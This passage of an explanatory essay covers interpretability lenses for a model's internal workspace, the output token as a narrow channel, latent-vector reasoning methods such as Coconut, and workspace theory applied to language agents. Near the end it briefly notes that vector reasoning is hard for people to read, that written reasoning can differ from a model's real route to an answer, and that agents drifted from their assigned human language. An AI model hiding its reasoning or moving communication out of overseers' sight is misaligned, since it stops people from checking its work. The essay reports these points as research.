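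Two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, then changing "France" also changes "Paris" directly, and the test can't show that the model reasons from one to the other. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. He finds Anthropic's evidence on this point convincing because, in Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate concept had a larger effect than swapping the answer.

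A replication on much older and smaller models failed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens in GPT-2 small and medium. The J-lens was worse at recovering the next token in all 11 layers of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Recovering the next token is a poor test of a tool for finding unspoken concepts, but the J-lens was also worse at recovering the next few tokens, which it should be good at. The post also warns that a lens can score well on such tests just by favouring common tokens. In a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* (2026) gave the J-lens a prompt about the animal that spins webs and found "Spiders" at the top of the readout several layers before the logit lens showed it, though this is a single example.

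### Does a wider model hold more?

The open models don't yet show how the size of the workspace changes with the width of the residual stream. Wang and Reid counted how many words from a list were present at once, and got the lowest number in the largest model:

| Model | Words by rank in the readout | Words by reconstructing the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 1.8 | 3.6 |
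| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Wang and Reid compare these figures with about 25 in Claude, but 25 is the number of active J-lens vectors. The closest figure for words in Claude is about six, so the gap is smaller than they suggest. The counts roughly doubled when they changed the method, and a stricter threshold reduced Qwen's count to 0.1. They conclude that they were measuring the reach of the lens rather than the models' memory.

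They also argue that the lens can't detect a concept that a model is holding but not currently using to choose its next word. This is too broad. The lens uses the same direction for a concept in every prompt, so it will detect an idle concept unless the model stores it in some other form. For example, Claude's readout showed citrus fruits while Claude was copying a sentence about a painting.

Bakouch uses "capacity" for a different quantity, the participation ratio of the J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens. In the middle layers it was between 200 and 600. This ratio measures how many directions the full set of vectors spreads over, not how many are active at once.

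The explanations for a narrow workspace make different predictions about what happens when the stream is widened. If interference between features sets the limit, doubling the width should roughly double the number of features that can be active at once. If the limit comes from reusing the same features for different objects, a wider stream should hold more detail about each idea but no more ideas. Testing this would take a family of models that differ in width but share their training data and vocabulary, since differences in data or vocabulary could also change the results.

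## Is the output token a second, narrower broadcast?

Widening the residual stream would not widen the link from a language model's last layers back to its first, because each pass through the layers ends with a single token, and only that token carries results back.

### Up the layers and along the text

Information in a transformer moves up the layers at each position and forward along the text through attention. An attention head reads earlier positions only at its own depth. If a 40-layer model computes an intermediate result in layer 30 at the tenth token, only layers 31 to 40 can read that result at the eleventh token and every later one.

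The output token gets around this limit. After layer 40, the model samples a token, and that token's embedding enters layer 1 at the next position. All 40 layers can then use it at that position and, through attention, at every later one.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 to complete without writing out any steps. With layers numbered on a scale of 0 to 100, 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. With a few more operations, Claude might have run out of layers. If it writes down "21", it can start the next step at the first layer.

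### How much the token carries

A token's embedding has as many numbers as the residual stream, but it comes from a fixed table. Specifying one entry in a table of 100,000 tokens takes at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Storing a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times as many.

That ratio exaggerates the loss, because later layers can recover less information from a vector than its storage size implies. Specifying Claude's 25 or so active J-lens vectors would take only 332 bits even if they could be chosen freely, and 20 tokens can carry that much. The six or so unrelated words in the list experiment take about 70 bits, or a little over four tokens. Contents that the J-lens misses would raise these figures.

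Most tokens also carry less than the maximum. At 1 bit per character, a four-character token of English carries about 4 bits, which is within the 1 to 8 bits per broadcast estimated from human behaviour.

These bits don't always carry new information. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the earlier text determines the choice, and anyone who could repeat the computation would learn nothing from the token. The model's first layers can't repeat the computation, so the token gives them a result that took the whole network to compute. But when a model samples between two equally likely tokens, the one bit in its choice reflects only chance.

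### One winner at every step

The output token reaches more of the model than anything within a single forward pass. It feeds back to the early layers, one of the things Butlin and colleagues found missing when they considered the residual stream as a workspace. The model selects only one token at each step, although later layers can still read the vectors that favoured other tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way Claude uses its workspace. On this view, workspace processing can continue for any number of steps, but a severe bandwidth limit interrupts it at regular intervals. A person, by contrast, can develop a thought over many cycles without putting it into words. Dehaene and Naccache also describe successive tokens as a loop that partly makes up for the transformer's lack of recurrence.

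Contents enter the output token in a less workspace-like way, because a model has to produce a token at every step, whether or not it has a result worth sharing. Tait and colleagues count a capacity limit only if the system enforces it when selecting what to share, not if it is a by-product of the implementation. The limit of one token per step looks more like a by-product of generating text. Tait and colleagues also don't accept re-reading a long history as evidence that a system maintains its workspace contents.

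### Reasoning on the page

When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space contents, Claude's performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, held up much better if it wrote out its reasoning than if it answered directly. They infer that Claude needs its internal workspace less when it can write down intermediate results.

Part of the difference may arise because the researchers spared the vectors for tokens that Claude was likely to say next. In written reasoning, every intermediate result is the next token at some point, so its vector is spared when Claude needs to write it, whereas in a direct answer only the final number's vector is spared. Each written step is also easier than the whole problem, so Claude may be able to do more of it with practised routines outside the J-space.

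### Feeding back a vector

If the token is a harmful bottleneck, a model should reason better when it can pass a whole vector back to its first layer. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which introduced a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". The model uses its final vector at one position as the input at the next, without choosing a word in between. After a fixed number of these steps, it returns to producing words and gives its answer. Researchers call this kind of method latent reasoning.

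The team began with a model that had learned to write out its reasoning. At each stage of training, they replaced one more written step with one or two vectors and trained the model to predict the rest of the text. The vectors only had to help with that prediction and did not have to encode the missing words.

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and three sets of problems. Two of the sets, ProntoQA and ProsQA, are logic puzzles about invented categories, and ProsQA has more branches that lead nowhere. In one control, the model got fixed "pause" tokens in place of the vectors. The tokens give the model extra positions to compute in, but they are the same for every problem, so they return no results to the first layer.

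| What the model does before answering | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Feeds back vectors | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Reads pause tokens, same staged training | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, same staged training | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Nothing, ordinary training | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, vectors beat words by almost 20 points, but pause tokens did nearly as well as vectors, so most of the gain came from the staged training rather than the wider link. The content of the vectors clearly helped only on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy from 24.1% to 34.1%. Written reasoning did better still on that test. But the vectors saved time, because the model generated about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25, counting each vector as a token.

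Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can hold several options at once. In one puzzle, the model had to work out what Alex is, starting from four categories. When the team made it switch to words after one vector, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two vectors, it gave "rorpus", which follows from a different starting category, a probability of 0.87. A model that had to write its most likely word after the first step would have committed to "lempus". The team compares this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch at one level before going deeper.

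Spread-out probabilities are weak evidence for such a search, because any uncertain model produces them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes the parallel search as a hypothesis. The claim that a transformer could work this way has better support. In 2025 Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer that feeds back vectors can determine whether one point in a graph leads to another. The number of steps it needs equals the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between points. The fastest known method that uses words takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points, though a faster one may exist.

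### Vectors that carry nothing about the problem

Later methods narrowed the gap with written reasoning. Zhenyi Shen and colleagues' CODI (2025) trained one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and to have a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases. With GPT-2, it roughly matched written reasoning on GSM8K.

A high score doesn't show that the vectors carry the reasoning. *CALR* (2026) examines a system that learns its vectors from images of written reasoning. The system scored 43% with its own vectors, 42% with vectors from a different problem, and 43% with the same constant vectors for every problem. Removing the vectors or replacing them with random ones cut accuracy to 1%. The vectors apparently put the model into the right state for answering but, despite their width, carried almost no useful information about the problem.

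*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) argues that vectors are hard to supervise, inspect or correct because they lack fixed reference points like the tokens of a vocabulary, and proposes converting the vectors into discrete codes. In *CALR*'s tests, however, a discrete system largely ignored its codes, so making a channel narrow and discrete does not guarantee that the system will use it. The system scored about 53% with the codes and 51% without them, but only 1% when the part that produces the answer had no access to the question.

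### Do narrow steps help?

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that choosing a word commits the model to one path, which allows precise computation but makes early mistakes more harmful.

The gain in precision resembles the advantage of digital over analogue signals. Suppose a model keeps a running total as a continuous quantity, with each step adding a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps, the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the total rounds to the wrong whole number about a third of the time. If the model rounds after every step, as it does when it writes the number down, it almost never makes a mistake. The narrow channel removes noise and unneeded detail, but it also removes useful information about uncertainty, so the written number doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong.

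Written reasoning can also take many more steps than latent reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that latent methods typically use only about ten vectors, while written reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Ten vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers take 655,360 bits to store, while 20,000 tokens at 4 bits each carry only 80,000 bits. But the model runs through all its layers 20,000 times in a row to produce the tokens and only ten times to produce the vectors, so the narrower link can support a longer computation.

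These results don't isolate the effect of width, because Coconut differs from written reasoning in the width of the link, the number of steps and the training. Reasoning in words also has an advantage because language models learn from text. When Hao and colleagues trained a model to use vectors without first teaching it to reason in words, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model that answered directly. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that a model can reason as efficiently with abstract discrete tokens as with vectors. If so, the savings come from taking fewer steps rather than from making each step wider.

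Some methods combine words and vectors. "Soft thinking" feeds back a mixture of word embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and *ThinkRouter* (2026) switches between the two depending on the model's confidence.

Reasoning in vectors is also harder for people to read. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes both the efficiency of continuous thoughts and the safety concern about them to the fact that they don't have to pass through a vocabulary. Researchers can still recover some of the content. Hao and colleagues converted a vector from a word problem into tokens and found intermediate values of the calculation, and lens studies have recovered concepts from looped models. Written reasoning isn't a complete record either, since a model can reach its answer by a different route from the one it writes down.

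### Agents that share text

Text can also connect the parts of a larger system. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores observations, beliefs and plans as text for later calls. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if workspace theory is correct, such agents could easily become conscious, in the sense of having felt experience. Most of their argument concerns whether the agents have a workspace.

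Their conditions are close to Butlin and colleagues' four indicators, but the workspace only has to broadcast to enough modules, not all of them. Contents must also compete to get through a bottleneck, partly on their own strength, and the workspace must process what gets in.

They start with the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town. Each agent records everything it perceives, believes and plans in one text file, and selects entries by importance, recency and relevance when it has to act. The agents fall short of having a global workspace because nothing has to compete to enter the file, and it isn't clear that they have separate modules.

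Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would therefore give the agent separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A competition function would periodically select the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranked beliefs, desires and plans to enter the workspace. If each of these 50 items is a sentence of 20 tokens, the selection carries about 4,000 bits, far more than one token carries and far more than the estimates for the J-space. The number 50 is only an example, so the design is not evidence about how narrow a workspace has to be.

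One objection is that very simple systems could meet the same conditions. A network of about five artificial neurons (two for sensing, two for the workspace and one for action) would come close, and few people would call it conscious. Another is that workspace theory explains which information is conscious within a person, but having a workspace may not be enough to make a different kind of system conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most functional theories face both problems. They ask critics to name the missing condition and show that language agents lack it. Butlin and colleagues think the theory may well leave out such conditions, because everyone in the experiments behind it already meets them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that readers who find conscious language agents implausible can treat the argument as evidence against workspace theory.

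Tait and colleagues argue that, even leaving consciousness aside, several calls to one model with different prompts are separate modules only if they have different states, interfaces or causal roles. And if a programmer decides what counts as relevant, the selection may reflect the programmer's judgement more than anything the system does. They still found much stronger signs of a workspace in five designs built around language models, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, than in the models alone.

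The designer of such a system chooses what passes between its parts, but training can change what the messages mean. He and Wu cite translation agents that drifted away from the human language they were supposed to use with each other.

Agents can also exchange messages wider than text. In 2023 Chau Pham and colleagues had language models debate by sending each other probability-weighted averages of word embeddings. They did not retrain the models, so this comes closer to testing width alone. On five reasoning tasks, the wider messages improved results by 0.5 to 5% over debates in words.
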